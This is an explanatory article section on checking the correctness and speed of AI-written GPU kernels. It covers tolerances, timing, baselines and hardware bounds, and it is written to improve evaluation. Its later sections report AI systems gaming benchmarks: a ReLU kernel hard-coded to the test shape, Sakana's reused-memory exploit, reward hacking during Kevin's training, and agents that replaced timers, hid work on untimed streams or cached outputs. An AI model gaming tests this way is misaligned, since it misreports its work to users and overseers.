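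Much cruder mistakes can pass when the correct outputs are tiny. In KernelBench's softmax task, each row has 393,216 outputs that add up to 1, so they average about 0.0000025, far below the atol of 0.0001. Martínez and Sorensen found that the test accepted a kernel with a missing barrier, one that skipped half the outputs, and one that stored every value one position too far right. Even a kernel that returns only zeros passes, because the inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each exponential is between 1 and e and no output can exceed e/393,216, or about 0.000007. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* reports two AI-written softmax kernels that passed without doing the work.

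Setting atol to zero would catch the all-zero kernel, but it would also reject correct kernels whenever an output should be zero and rounding leaves a tiny nonzero value. Better inputs help more: on a smaller matrix, the kernels that skipped or shifted outputs were wrong by up to 0.00077 and 0.00065 respectively, enough to fail.

Long chains of operations make a good tolerance harder to find, because later steps can hide an earlier error. For an attention block in *MKEvolve* (2026), an absolute tolerance of 0.001 rejected every correct output, while 0.01 missed two of five bugs. The paper recommends testing the components separately, but that is harder when the speedup comes from merging them into one kernel.

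### Correct kernels that fail

Martínez and Sorensen also saw a textbook matrix multiplication they had verified fail KernelBench's test with a difference of 53.5. The task multiplies a matrix by a vector, and each output is a sum of 1,048,576 products. KernelBench draws the inputs uniformly between 0 and 1, so a product averages 1/4 and an output is about 262,000, not of order one, as they say. The difference is therefore about 0.02% of the output, and the tolerance was about 26.

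The error comes from adding the products one at a time. Once the running total passes 131,072, neighbouring FP32 numbers are 1/64 apart, so the GPU rounds every further addition to a multiple of 1/64. Martínez and Sorensen switched to Kahan summation, which tracks what each rounding loses and adds it back later. This reduced the difference to about 0.03, roughly the gap between neighbouring FP32 numbers of that size. The proof applies equally to both versions because it shows that the algebra is right but doesn't limit rounding error.

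Five AI-written Triton matrix multiplications failed because Triton's multiplication command uses TF32 by default on recent NVIDIA chips, even when the inputs are FP32. The kernels needed tolerances between 0.00073 and 0.00092, so they failed at 0.0001 and would have passed at 0.001. Switching to full FP32 multiplication fixed all five but made them considerably slower.

Sometimes the reference is the less accurate program. In Shi's example from the backward pass of RMSNorm, a 64-bit calculation gives 0.00146491. Liger-Kernel's BF16 kernel returned 0.00146484, and PyTorch's BF16 reference returned 0.0018158, which is 24% too high, so a test against PyTorch rejects the more accurate result. In Shi's experiments, PyTorch's default tolerances rejected 24% of correct runs of Liger-Kernel's operators and every correct run of two vLLM kernels.

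The choice of tolerance can also distort a benchmark's speed results. When Zhang and colleagues tightened the tolerance from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct Level 1 kernels fell from 99% to 83%, but the average speedup of its correct kernels rose from 0.90 to 1.25. The kernels were the same, but the stricter test excluded those for operations with long sums, which tended to be slow.

Zhang and colleagues defend a tolerance of 0.001 by estimating the rounding error of a million-term sum at 0.00012. They use twice the correct rounding unit for FP32, so the estimate should be about 0.00006. Their conclusion probably still holds, because the error from several sums in a row, with exponentials in between, could exceed 0.0001.

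### Silently lower precision

Suppose a user supplies an FP32 program and an AI system returns a kernel that converts the inputs to FP16, multiplies them on the tensor cores and converts the result back to FP32. The kernel is faster and passes the test, but it's debatable whether lowering the precision is an optimization or cheating.

Ouyang and colleagues openly allowed lower precision for the Stanford kernels of May 2025, as long as errors stayed within 0.01. The convolution described earlier switched to FP16 under this rule, and the search eventually made it 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's FP32 version. Lin and colleagues, by contrast, count computing an FP32 problem in FP16 as an exploit, and it was the one their agents tried most often. They make an exception when the input and output formats match and the result meets a tight tolerance, because some problems don't need all 32 bits.

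The Stanford rule was stated openly, so using it wasn't cheating. But passing at 0.01 doesn't make a kernel a safe replacement for FP32 code, because a single tolerance can't distinguish the risks of different lower-precision formats. An input of 70,000 is ordinary in FP32 but becomes infinity in FP16, and tests with random inputs between 0 and 1 won't reveal this. FP16 also loses small changes to large values, since 1 + 0.0001 rounds back to 1. TF32 has the same number of fraction bits as FP16, but it keeps FP32's range and adds up the products in FP32, so switching to it is usually less risky.

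Listing the permitted formats in the specification would be clearer. Shi calls this a *precision plan*. It gives the format of every stored value and running total, and the accuracy of functions such as exponentials, but leaves the order of additions open. A kernel that rounds to FP16 where the plan requires FP32 is then wrong by definition, even if the error is small. A user who accepts FP16 can specify it, so the AI system doesn't have to infer from the tolerance whether FP16 is allowed.

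### Error bounds calculated from the input

A precision plan also makes it possible to calculate a separate tolerance for each output. Let u be the largest relative error from a single rounding, which is 2^-24 for FP32. For a sum of n products, the classical worst-case error is about

```
n * u * (sum of the products' absolute values)
```

Rounding errors partly cancel, though, so the error typically grows with √n instead of n. For the million-term sums above, the worst-case formula allows an error of about 16,000, which is too large to be useful, while the √n estimate is about 16. The difference of 53.5 is roughly three times that estimate, which is plausible for a correct kernel. A probabilistic bound therefore includes a safety factor, and a factor of 7 would accept the textbook kernel.

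Shi's tool, numoracle, extends this method to whole kernels. It evaluates the reference in 64-bit arithmetic and uses the precision plan to work out how far each output may differ on that input. Shi tested it on 13 Triton operators and on 124 versions with deliberate faults.

| Measure | numoracle | Four fixed tolerance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty versions detected, out of 124 | 116 | 59 to 83 |
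| Correct Liger-Kernel runs rejected | 0% | 0.2% to 24% |

Tolerance checks detected fewer faults than numoracle even after careful tuning. Shi tried 400 tolerance settings. Among those that rejected at most 1% of correct runs in every group of Liger-Kernel inputs, the best detected 31 of 53 faults, compared with 50 for numoracle.

The method requires someone to write the reference step by step, with a format for each operation, and the tool has to measure how each GPU rounds inside its tensor cores. The probabilistic bound assumes that rounding errors average out, which fails for inputs such as a tensor of identical values. The method also still needs good test inputs. Three of the eight faults that numoracle missed put ε in the wrong place, much like the InstanceNorm bug. Two of those three were in Liger-Kernel, and numoracle caught both when it was given rows whose variance was close to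 ε.

### Identical bits

Some correctness checks need no numerical tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) tests whether a kernel handles infinities and NaNs properly, gives the same result each time and works for other shapes. In a collection of kernels already accepted as correct, 39.5% failed. Some of those failures are disputable, since a task may fix the shape or rule out infinities.

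**Bitwise reproducibility** means that the same program, run on the same input and machine, returns exactly the same bits. A kernel lacks it if its threads add their subtotals in a varying order, but a language model's forward pass usually contains no such additions, according to an analysis from Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, quoted in Willison (2025). Language models give varying answers mainly because a server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch depends on how busy the server is.

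Batch size matters because a kernel may use it to decide how to divide a sum. With few requests, it splits each sum into more pieces to keep the GPU busy. Take the four numbers 100,000,000, 1, −100,000,000 and 1, whose exact sum is 2. In FP32:

```
one piece:   ((100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000) + 1   = 1
two pieces:  (100,000,000 + 1) + (-100,000,000 + 1)  = 0
```

A kernel has **batch invariance** if a request's output is bit-for-bit the same regardless of the batch's size, the other requests in it and the request's position. This is stricter than reproducibility, because a kernel can return identical bits every time it runs a given batch but different bits for the same request when another user's request joins the batch. In *God Does Not Play Dice*, Bao, Wang and Chen (2026) examined 83 published AI-written kernels to which this property applies and confirmed violations in 19.

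The BIEvolve tool rejects a kernel if its source code lets the batch size affect how it splits a sum. It also runs the same request in several batches and compares the results bit for bit. Adding these checks to three AI kernel writers raised the share of batch-invariant kernels from 67.6% to 91.9%, and the kernels kept 91.8% of their original speedup on average. One of the three systems produced slightly faster kernels with the checks, so an agent can sometimes find another fast schedule that meets the stricter rule.

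Batch invariance has slowed complete serving systems. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the overhead at about 61.5% for Thinking Machines Lab's kernels and 34% after SGLang's developers improved the integration. In one case in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request for reproducible output forced the whole batch through slower kernels and cut throughput by 56%. But *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports minimal overhead. Its developers wrote two attention kernels for different situations and made both add in the same order. Much of the slowdown therefore seems to come from a lack of optimized kernels, which AI systems could help write.

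A server can also avoid the need for full batch invariance. LLM-42 generates text with fast kernels, recomputes it in a fixed way and discards any part that doesn't match. *CoRun* (2026) keeps the shape of the work constant, partly by padding batches to a fixed size, so most kernels only need to give the same result for a request when its position in the batch or the other requests change. Both methods are for language models, and *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) found no tested equivalent for image generators.

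Getting identical bits on every run is not evidence that a kernel is accurate. The softmax kernel that returns only zeros is reproducible and batch-invariant, so checks for these properties have to accompany a comparison with the reference.

### The effect on the whole model

Users of a language model care more about its answers than about the last digits of a matrix product, so one could accept any kernel that leaves the model's benchmark scores or training loss unchanged. This test is a sensible way to choose a number format, because no formula for rounding error can predict whether a model will still answer questions well in FP8.

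A model's benchmark score is a poor way to find faulty kernels. The rest of the model may cancel out an error on the benchmark questions but not on others, and a lower score doesn't show which kernel caused it. If two candidate words have almost equal probabilities, even a difference in the last bit can change which one the model outputs, and every later word may then differ. Such a change can be harmless, so a different answer doesn't prove that a kernel is wrong. Bao and colleagues measured only the outputs of individual kernels and left the effect on generated text to future work.

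Whole-model tests are also too slow to run on each of the hundreds of candidate kernels in a search. A company could instead use them once to choose the precision plan, then check every new kernel against that plan with bounds calculated from the input.

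## How GPU speedups are measured and mismeasured

A kernel that passes its correctness test still has to be faster than the code it would replace. Its speedup is the baseline's running time divided by its own. This ratio can change with the baseline, the GPU, the input sizes and the number format, so a reported speedup means little unless all four are stated. A speedup is valid if both programs do all the required work on the same inputs and hardware, with the accuracy the specification requires, and the timer covers all of that work. Measurements often fail to meet these conditions even when nobody is cheating.

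### Timing a single kernel

A program launches a kernel by adding it to a queue on the GPU, called a stream, and continues without waiting for the kernel to finish. Reading the clock just before and just after the launch therefore measures only how long the queuing took. To time the kernel itself, SOL-ExecBench puts markers called CUDA events before and after it in the stream and compares when the GPU reached them. The markers have to be in the same stream as the kernel. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab found KernelBench results in which the work ran on one stream and the timer on another, so the kernels looked much too fast. SOL-ExecBench bans extra streams for this reason, which also rules out some legitimate parallel work.

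The first few runs of a kernel tend to be slow, because the software may still be compiling it and an idle GPU takes a moment to raise its clock speed. If the baseline runs first and its timing includes these delays, the new kernel's measured speedup will be too high. Lin and colleagues discard 10 warm-up runs, time the next 50, do all of this three times and report the mean.

Repeating a run can also distort the timing, because the inputs may still be in the GPU's L2 cache from the previous run. Reading 80 MB from a B200's main memory takes at least 10 microseconds, and a kernel avoids most of that time if the data is already in the cache. SOL-ExecBench fills a 256 MB buffer with zeros before every timed run to push out the old data, and it copies the inputs to new addresses. Starting with a cold cache puts the baseline and the tested kernel under the same conditions, though it isn't always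 realistic, because in a working model the previous kernel has often just written the data that the next one reads.

GPUs also change their clock speed with temperature and power use. SOL-ExecBench locks the B200's clock at 1,500 MHz. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system of AI agents that timed its kernels on unlocked GPUs running at up to 1,965 MHz. Dividing the benchmark's published baseline times by the system's own kernel times gave an average speedup of 5.30, compared with 4.47 when the official site's timings replaced the system's own wherever they were available. The clock was up to 31% faster but inflated the result by only 19%, probably because a faster processor clock doesn't speed up the memory. Locking the clock makes results repeatable, but GPUs in production usually run unlocked, and the faster of two kernels at 1,500 MHz may not be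 the faster one in production.

For very small problems, the launch can take longer than the computation. Suppose a launch takes 5 microseconds, after which the baseline runs for 8 microseconds and the new kernel for 2. The new kernel is four times as fast, but the measured speedup is 13/7, or about 1.9. Dozens of KernelBench tasks were this small, so the Stanford lab enlarged them to take between 1 and 15 milliseconds on an H100. The ReLU task, for example, went from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) instead uses a profiler that records only the time a kernel spends running on the GPU. This measures the kernel more cleanly, but users have to wait for launches too. Merging five kernels into one saves four launches, and the profiler leaves out that part of the benefit.

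### Input shapes and averages

Because a kernel's speed depends on the input size, each SOL-ExecBench problem has about 16 sets of input dimensions, for example with batch sizes from 1 to 64 and sequence lengths from 128 to 8,192. On one problem, Qu and colleagues had a kernel that was fast on small inputs and averaged 1.93 times the baseline's speed, and a tensor-core kernel that averaged 1.40 times. An agent combined them, using the first for small inputs and the second for large ones, which raised the average to 2.10. Someone who tested only large inputs might have discarded the first kernel, even though it had a higher average than the second.

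Testing on sixteen shapes can still miss a fault. In the same project, an early kernel for the backward pass of an attention block ran at 5.73 times the baseline's speed and passed on every official shape. It failed on some extra shapes because it multiplied in FP16 and its rounding error grew with the length of the sums. Fixing it cut the speedup to 4.17 times, but the search later reached 15.20 times by building on the fixed version.

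Averaging speedups over many kernels can hide slowdowns. Suppose a model spends 9 milliseconds on one operation and 1 millisecond on another. A new kernel for the first operation runs at half the original speed, and a new kernel for the second runs four times as fast. The speedups are 0.5 and 4, with an arithmetic mean of 2.25 and a geometric mean (the square root of their product) of 1.41. Both means are above 1, but the model now takes 18.25 milliseconds instead of 10.

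Benchmarks usually report the geometric mean of speedups because a single huge value distorts it less than it distorts the arithmetic mean. On the 209 problems that Qu and colleagues entered on the public boards, their kernels had a geometric mean speedup of 4.40 over the baseline, including one kernel that was 1,062 times as fast. Leaving that kernel out lowers the geometric mean only to about 4.29, but it would have added about 5 to an arithmetic mean by itself. The 4.40 also includes 21 kernels with speedups below 1.5, two of which were slower than the baseline, at 0.30 and 0.96 times its speed. For the problem with the 0.96 result, *KernelArc* (2026) had already reported a kernel faster than the baseline. Anyone who wants to use such kernels should look at the individual results, keep the old code where it is faster, and weight each speedup by the time the model spends on that operation.

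### The choice of baseline

Even with perfect timing, a kernel's speedup depends heavily on the baseline. Qu and colleagues' kernels were 11.2 times as fast as the output of `torch.compile`, PyTorch's own compiler, but 4.47 times as fast as SOL-ExecBench's baseline. The faster clock explains a factor of 1.19 between these results, and the difference between the two baselines explains the remaining factor of 2.11. Speedups are much smaller against expert code. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared its agents' kernels mostly with expert libraries such as cuBLAS and FlashAttention-4, and found an average speedup of 1.10.

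KernelBench-Verified, which researchers at Meta and Stanford published in July 2026, measured how much the baseline and the test inputs had made AI-written kernels look better than they were. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models the standard KernelBench prompt, took five independent attempts at each task and kept the fastest correct one. They ran everything on an NVIDIA H200 and made two corrections to the usual evaluation.

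Zhang and colleagues corrected the baseline by switching on TF32, which PyTorch leaves off by default for matrix multiplication. With TF32 off, a generated kernel could appear much faster just by using tensor cores that the baseline left idle. They also added hidden tests that multiplied KernelBench's usual inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1.

With both corrections, the average speedup of GPT-5.5, the best of the models, fell from 1.43 to 0.88. The table shows the corrected results. The last two columns cover only Level 2, the short sequences of operations.

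| Model | Average speedup | Tasks solved correctly | Tasks solved faster than PyTorch | Level 2 speedup, FP32 | Level 2 speedup, BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 98.4% | 53.0% | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.80 | 90.7% | 51.4% | 0.73 | 1.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.61 | 89.9% | 39.7% | 0.57 | 1.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 87.9% | 42.1% | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.57 | 94.3% | 40.5% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
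| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.48 | 96.8% | 42.9% | 0.65 | 1.19 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.47 | 93.5% | 40.9% | 0.62 | 1.10 |

Changing the baseline lowered the measured speedups more than adding the hidden tests did. At Level 2, where matrix multiplications and convolutions take most of the time, the new baseline cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests then cut it to 0.85. At Level 1, which has many simple operations that don't use tensor cores, the hidden tests cut it from 1.37 to 1.17, and the new baseline then cut it to 0.90. Of the 250 tasks, the new baseline cut at least one model's speedup by half or more on 59, and at least one model's kernel failed the hidden tests on 35. Six tasks are in both groups.

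A TF32 baseline is reasonable for people who would switch TF32 on anyway, and the test's tolerance of 0.001 is loose enough for generated kernels to use it too. It is less fair to a kernel that multiplies in full FP32, because the baseline is then faster but less accurate. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples suggests that this happened. The task is a matrix multiplication followed by four smaller operations. GPT-5.5 merged the small operations and left the multiplication to cuBLAS, and the result ran at 0.21 times the baseline's speed. Zhang and colleagues explain that the multiplication takes about 0.8 ms of the baseline's 0.95 ms, so merging the rest saves little. But at 0.21 times the baseline's speed, the new program took about 4.5 ms, and poorly merged small operations are unlikely to add that much. More probably, the multiplication ran in full FP32 without the tensor cores. If so,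 part of the drop to 0.88 reflects a precision setting more than the quality of the kernels.

The BF16 results support the same conclusion. PyTorch uses the tensor cores for BF16 by default, so neither side gains an advantage from a setting. GPT-5.5's solution to the same task, which again merged the operations that need little computation, ran at 1.70 times PyTorch's speed. The model's Level 2 average was 1.63. Because BF16 multiplication is twice as fast as TF32 multiplication, the other operations make up a larger share of the running time, and merging them gives a larger speedup. The 1.63 average somewhat overstates GPT-5.5's performance because it covers only correct kernels, and GPT-5.5 solved 84.5% of the Level 2 tasks in BF16, compared with 99% in FP32.

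### A ReLU kernel that did nothing

The most striking kernel that the hidden tests caught was for ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others alone. KernelBench's inputs for this task are never negative, so the correct output is the same as the input. GPT-5.5's program worked like this:

```
if x has shape (4096, 393216):
    return x
else:
    return real_relu_kernel(x)
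```

The shape in the first line is the one the benchmark uses. The program passed the standard test with a speedup of 374, the highest in the study, but failed on negative inputs. Testing other shapes would not have caught the error, because the program runs a real ReLU kernel for those. A person reading the code could have spotted the `if` statement in seconds.

Other failures looked like honest mistakes. GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which saves a pass over the data but can lose precision when the two values are nearly equal. The error stayed below 0.0001 on the standard inputs but reached 0.236 when the test tripled them.

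### Memory results and limits of the study

The memory results partly depended on the size of the task. GPT-5.5's kernels had lower peak memory use than PyTorch on 82% of the single operations but only 36% of the complete models. Merging operations saves memory because the program no longer stores every intermediate result. For GELU, which the PyTorch reference computes with seven separate kernels, GPT-5.5's merged kernel was 8.5 times as fast and used about half the memory. But a plausible optimization can worsen both speed and memory use. Gemini 3 Flash stored transposed copies of a network's weights to avoid a step that cuBLAS already handles with little overhead. Its program used 1.81 times as much memory as PyTorch and ran at 0.26 times the speed.

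Zhang and colleagues tested these models in May 2026, and all of the companies' best models have since improved. The models also had to write each kernel in one attempt, without compiling it, timing it or seeing an error message. Agents that get this feedback do far better, so the finding that no model beat PyTorch on average is weak evidence of what AI systems can do now. A slow baseline, however, can also inflate a stronger model's measured speedup just as easily.

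### Hardware bounds

A software baseline can be badly tuned, and it changes with every new version. The hardware provides a more stable reference point, because a chip can perform only so many operations and move only so many bytes per second. The *roofline* model turns these limits into a minimum running time:

```
T_bound = max(operations / peak operations per second,
              bytes moved / peak bytes per second)
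```

The formula takes the larger of the arithmetic time and the data-transfer time because a GPU can compute and move data at once. The Stanford lab gives the example of multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices in BF16 on an H100. This takes about 137 billion operations, and the chip can do 990 trillion per second, so the arithmetic needs at least 0.14 milliseconds. Reading both inputs and writing the output once takes only 0.03 milliseconds. If a kernel's measured time is less than 0.14 milliseconds, either the kernel isn't doing all the work or the timer is wrong.

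This check would have exposed the ReLU kernel without any new inputs. The kernel's input and output are 6.4 GB each, and an H200 can move 4.8 TB per second, so a real ReLU takes at least 2.7 milliseconds. A speedup of 374 would be possible only if PyTorch took about a second, but it takes a few milliseconds. Smaller false speedups are harder to catch this way, because few programs run close to the minimum time. According to *SOLAR* (2026), a paper on NVIDIA's tool for calculating these minimums, PyTorch takes on average 4.3 times the minimum on KernelBench's single operations and 54.6 times on its complete models. A kernel that skips half its work could therefore still take longer than the minimum and pass the check.

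The bound also depends on the algorithm. SOLAR counts the operations in the PyTorch reference, and another algorithm may need fewer. For example, multiplying a matrix by its own transpose gives a symmetric result, so a kernel can compute half of it and copy the rest. *D2K-Bench* (2026) found that rewritten versions of Muon, a method for training neural networks, could run faster than the bound for the original program, and it stopped using scores based on the bound. SOLAR also uses only the shapes of the inputs, so its bound doesn't account for savings that depend on the input values. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the bound as a reason to investigate both the kernel and the bound.

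### The SOL score

SOL stands for speed of light, an engineers' term for the hardware limit. SOL-ExecBench's score combines this limit with a baseline:

```
score = (T_baseline - T_bound) / ((T_kernel - T_bound) + (T_baseline - T_bound))
```

An incorrect kernel scores zero. The table shows the scores of correct kernels when the bound is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100.

| Kernel's time | Speedup over the baseline | SOL score |
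|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 |

Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (r = 0.10) between a kernel's speedup over PyTorch and its distance from the bound. A kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take ten times as long as the hardware requires, if PyTorch was very slow. Engineers can use the speedup over their current code to decide whether to switch, and the distance from the bound to judge whether more optimization might be worthwhile.

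The SOL score has a reported correlation of 0.98 with the share of the gap between PyTorch and the bound that a kernel closes. This is weaker support for the score than it seems. When PyTorch is the baseline, as in this experiment, a kernel that closes a share f of the gap scores exactly 1/(2 − f), so the two must rise together.

The agents in that experiment had a median score of 0.732, which means they closed about 63% of the gap. Their solutions then became the public leaderboard's new baseline, worth 0.5, so its scores are measured against a harder standard. As of 11 November 2026, Qu and colleagues' kernels led three of the four boards, with average scores of 0.823 for single operations, 0.819 for merged operations and 0.910 for low-precision kernels. A system from Chen and colleagues led the fourth board, for language-model serving, on 30 October.

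Qu and colleagues' kernels have a median length of about 7,000 lines. Once a kernel is correct, its score depends only on its running time, so the benchmark gives agents no reason to write shorter or clearer code.

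## AI-written kernels whose speedups were not real

In February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to translate PyTorch programs into CUDA kernels and then improve them over many rounds. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch, and up to five times as fast as existing CUDA kernels (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). Its reported speedup was about 57 times for multiplication by a diagonal matrix, but complete models gained much less, for example 1.24 times for the image classifier EfficientNetB2. Sakana also released more than 17,000 of the kernels, which the accompanying paper by Lange and co-authors called a verified dataset.

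The kernels were public, so other people could run them, and an outside test found that one of the celebrated kernels was about three times slower than PyTorch. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, reports that a Twitter user examined the kernels and that some were bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation. Rerunning the code revealed the false speedup, but the explanation was in Sakana's evaluation program, which few people would have thought to read.

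The fault involved reused memory. The reference program computes the right answer and then releases some of the memory that held it. PyTorch doesn't erase released memory and may allocate the same block to the next program that needs memory. If the kernel receives that block for its output and writes nothing, the block still contains the right answer. The test then compares the reference's answer with itself, so a kernel that has done almost no work passes.

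Sakana had already thrown out some early results because of a similar problem, according to Halfacree's original article, written before the admission. The system had reused output from an earlier PyTorch run. The company's checks evidently missed other cases.

By 24 February Sakana had admitted the problem. In a statement that Halfacree quotes, it said that a memory exploit had let the system avoid the correctness check "in a number of cases" and that the system could also exploit the benchmark's tasks in other ways. Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper. According to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, Ha said that the system had "cheated" and that the real gain in preliminary results was 10% to 100%, or 1.1 to 2 times the original speed.

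Researchers still use Sakana's published kernels. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* compares its own results with them on 59 problems. For each problem, it uses the fastest supposedly correct kernel that passed a code review, which rejected kernels that gamed the test or only called PyTorch. The paper relies on Sakana's reported speedups instead of running the kernels, so the review could remove a kernel that visibly cheated but could not correct a bad timing.

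### What was left after the correction

Seven months later, many of the same researchers published a follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). Their improved system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x on 200 KernelBench tasks, which fell to 1.49x when they excluded tasks they considered compromised.

They excluded nearly 90 of the 200 tasks, most of them only because Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified the PyTorch reference as inefficient. The drop therefore reflects weak baselines as well as cheating, and the filter may have removed some real speedups. Two of the published kernels show how much the compromised cases differed.

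The first multiplies a matrix B by a diagonal matrix, and ran 51 times as fast as the reference:

```
reference:  build a full n-by-n matrix from the diagonal a, then multiply it by B
kernel:     C[i][j] = a[i] * B[i][j]
```

The reference does n multiplications for each output, nearly all by zero, while the kernel does one. The kernel computes the correct result, but a PyTorch programmer could get much of the same speedup by rewriting one line of the reference.

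The kernel also contains a memory error. Each block of threads handles 128 columns and writes a zero to every position it covers outside the matrix, although according to a comment it writes only to positions inside. If the matrix has 100 columns, columns 100 to 127 of one row occupy the same memory as the first 28 columns of the next, so the kernel can erase correct results. The error has no effect when the width is a multiple of 128 and the height is a multiple of 8, as is common in benchmarks. A careful reader can find the error in a minute or two, but only by checking the code against the comment.

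The second kernel had a speedup of 124. Its task applies a three-dimensional convolution, averages over the channels, and then takes a softmax over the single remaining channel. A softmax of one number is always 1, so the task's output is the same for every normal input. The kernel contains all the convolution loops but ignores their result and writes the constant. The compiler can delete the loops because nothing uses their result, which presumably explains the speed. Someone skimming the source would see a convolution that probably never runs, although a comment further down explains the shortcut. As with the references that always return zero, the fault is mainly in the task.

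Lange and colleagues then built robust-kbench, a benchmark that tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings and times it in more than one way. The best forward-pass kernels ran 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch, and backward-pass kernels gained less. When tested on new input shapes, the kernels for a ResNet block, part of an image model, stayed fast, but those for LayerNorm and a small linear layer lost some of their speedup.

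### The same fault in other projects

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025) had described the memory fault on 14 February, days before Sakana's announcement. METR's agents sped up KernelBench tasks by an average of 1.81 times with OpenAI's o3-mini, and their largest speedup on any task was 30 times. Before publication, the researchers inspected the solutions by hand and removed one because it was implausibly fast. They concluded that it had probably received memory that still held the reference's answer. They also discarded 17 solutions that used extra streams, because they could not time them reliably.

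Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025), in *Kevin*, found the same flaw in KernelBench's own test program while training a model to write kernels at Cognition AI. A kernel that computed only part of its output could pass because the rest of the memory still held the reference's answer. They fixed this by running the kernel before the reference, when the memory did not yet contain that answer.

The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab lists this fault among four common patterns in KernelBench v0.1. Another is the timing error described in the previous section, where the work runs on a different stream from the timer. In the third, the AI system calls PyTorch or cuBLAS instead of writing a kernel, and in the fourth it writes a kernel but never uses it.

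Calling a library breaks the benchmark's rules, but the speedup is still real, because the output is correct and a user would get the measured time. Library calls are a serious problem for someone training a model to write kernels, but a company that only wants fast code has no reason to object to them.

### Cheating during training

Scoring well by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task is known as reward hacking. Kevin's training shows how it can take over. The model received this score for each kernel:

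```
correct kernel:    0.3 + (reference time / kernel time)
incorrect kernel:  0
```

A program that copies the PyTorch reference scores 1.3 because it is correct and equally fast, while a genuine kernel that runs at half the reference's speed scores 0.8.

The training method makes this worse. It scores 16 attempts at the same task, then subtracts the average from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If 15 attempts fail and one copies the reference, the copy gets a weight of nearly 4 and each failure gets about −0.25. The copy would get the same weight for any positive score, because it is the only success. A model that can't yet write a working kernel therefore learns mainly from its hacks.

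Baronio and colleagues often saw this with a 7-billion-parameter model. Some of its programs copied the reference, and others put a broken kernel inside an error handler that fell back on PyTorch. They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that could write some working kernels without these tricks. They also gave a score of zero to any program that used PyTorch's ready-made operators or contained the Python keywords `try`, `except` or `pass`.

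The stronger model still found an easy way to score on tasks that combined a convolution with several simple operations. It merged the simple operations and left the convolution to PyTorch. Baronio and colleagues treated this as a hack because the convolution was the part worth optimizing. Treating it as a hack was right for teaching a model to write convolutions, but would be a bad rule for choosing production code, where a good engineer might well make the same choice because NVIDIA's convolution kernels are hard to beat.

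### How common the exploits are

SOL-ExecBench has the most detailed count. When Lin and colleagues ran their optimizer on the benchmark, their checks rejected 589 submissions (14.5%).

| What the program did | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculated in lower precision and converted the result back | 259 | 6.4% |
| Replaced functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Hid work on a stream that the timer did not record | 100 | 2.5% |
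| Stored the output during the correctness check and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The remaining 29 or so did things such as moving work to background threads or skipping the calculation after the first successful check. Whether lower precision is cheating depends on the specification. Excluding lower-precision cases, the checks rejected about 8% of submissions.

These figures cover one optimizer and only the exploits that its checks detected. The checks probably missed some exploits and may have rejected some legitimate programs. The rate could be very different for another model or set of instructions.

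Some exploits are hard to explain as accidents, such as replacing the function that reports a program's running time. Others could be ordinary bugs. In one case, an agent used a CUDA graph, which records a series of kernel launches so that the GPU can replay them with less overhead. The kernel ran on a different stream from the one being recorded, so it executed immediately and never became part of the recording. It put the right answer in the output during the correctness check, and every timed replay then did nothing. A human programmer could easily make this mistake. The speedup is false whether or not the agent intended it, so a benchmark can reject the kernel without determining intent. Intent matters more when deciding whether to trust the model with other work.

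### Compiled code hidden in the source

Lin and colleagues also saw submissions that contained precompiled machine code, which the program stored as a long string of text and loaded when it ran. A reviewer could not tell from reading the source what the GPU would execute.

A rule that only the source layer must be readable assumes that the program people read is the one the compiler turns into machine code. That assumption fails when the source contains embedded machine code, or when the agent submits a source file alongside a binary that somebody else built. To prevent this, evaluators can accept only source, compile it on their own machines, and reject anything that loads other code. Reviewers can reject a submission that contains an encoded string even if they can't work out what the string does.

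### What each defence misses

**Fresh inputs** are effective at catching programs that return stored results. SOL-ExecBench runs several correctness trials with new random values and copies the inputs to new addresses, so a program can't identify an old input by its location. But the values must differ in the right way. The ReLU program that returned its input unchanged would have passed any number of tests that used only positive inputs. New inputs also don't help when the reference always gives the same answer or when the program has altered the timer.

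Lin and colleagues compile and run each submission in its own process, and prepare the reference's answers separately, so nothing left over from one submission can affect the next. The timer is harder to protect because CUDA events have to run in the process that launches the kernel, alongside the code being tested. SOL-ExecBench therefore checks before and after each run that the important timing functions are still at their original addresses in memory.

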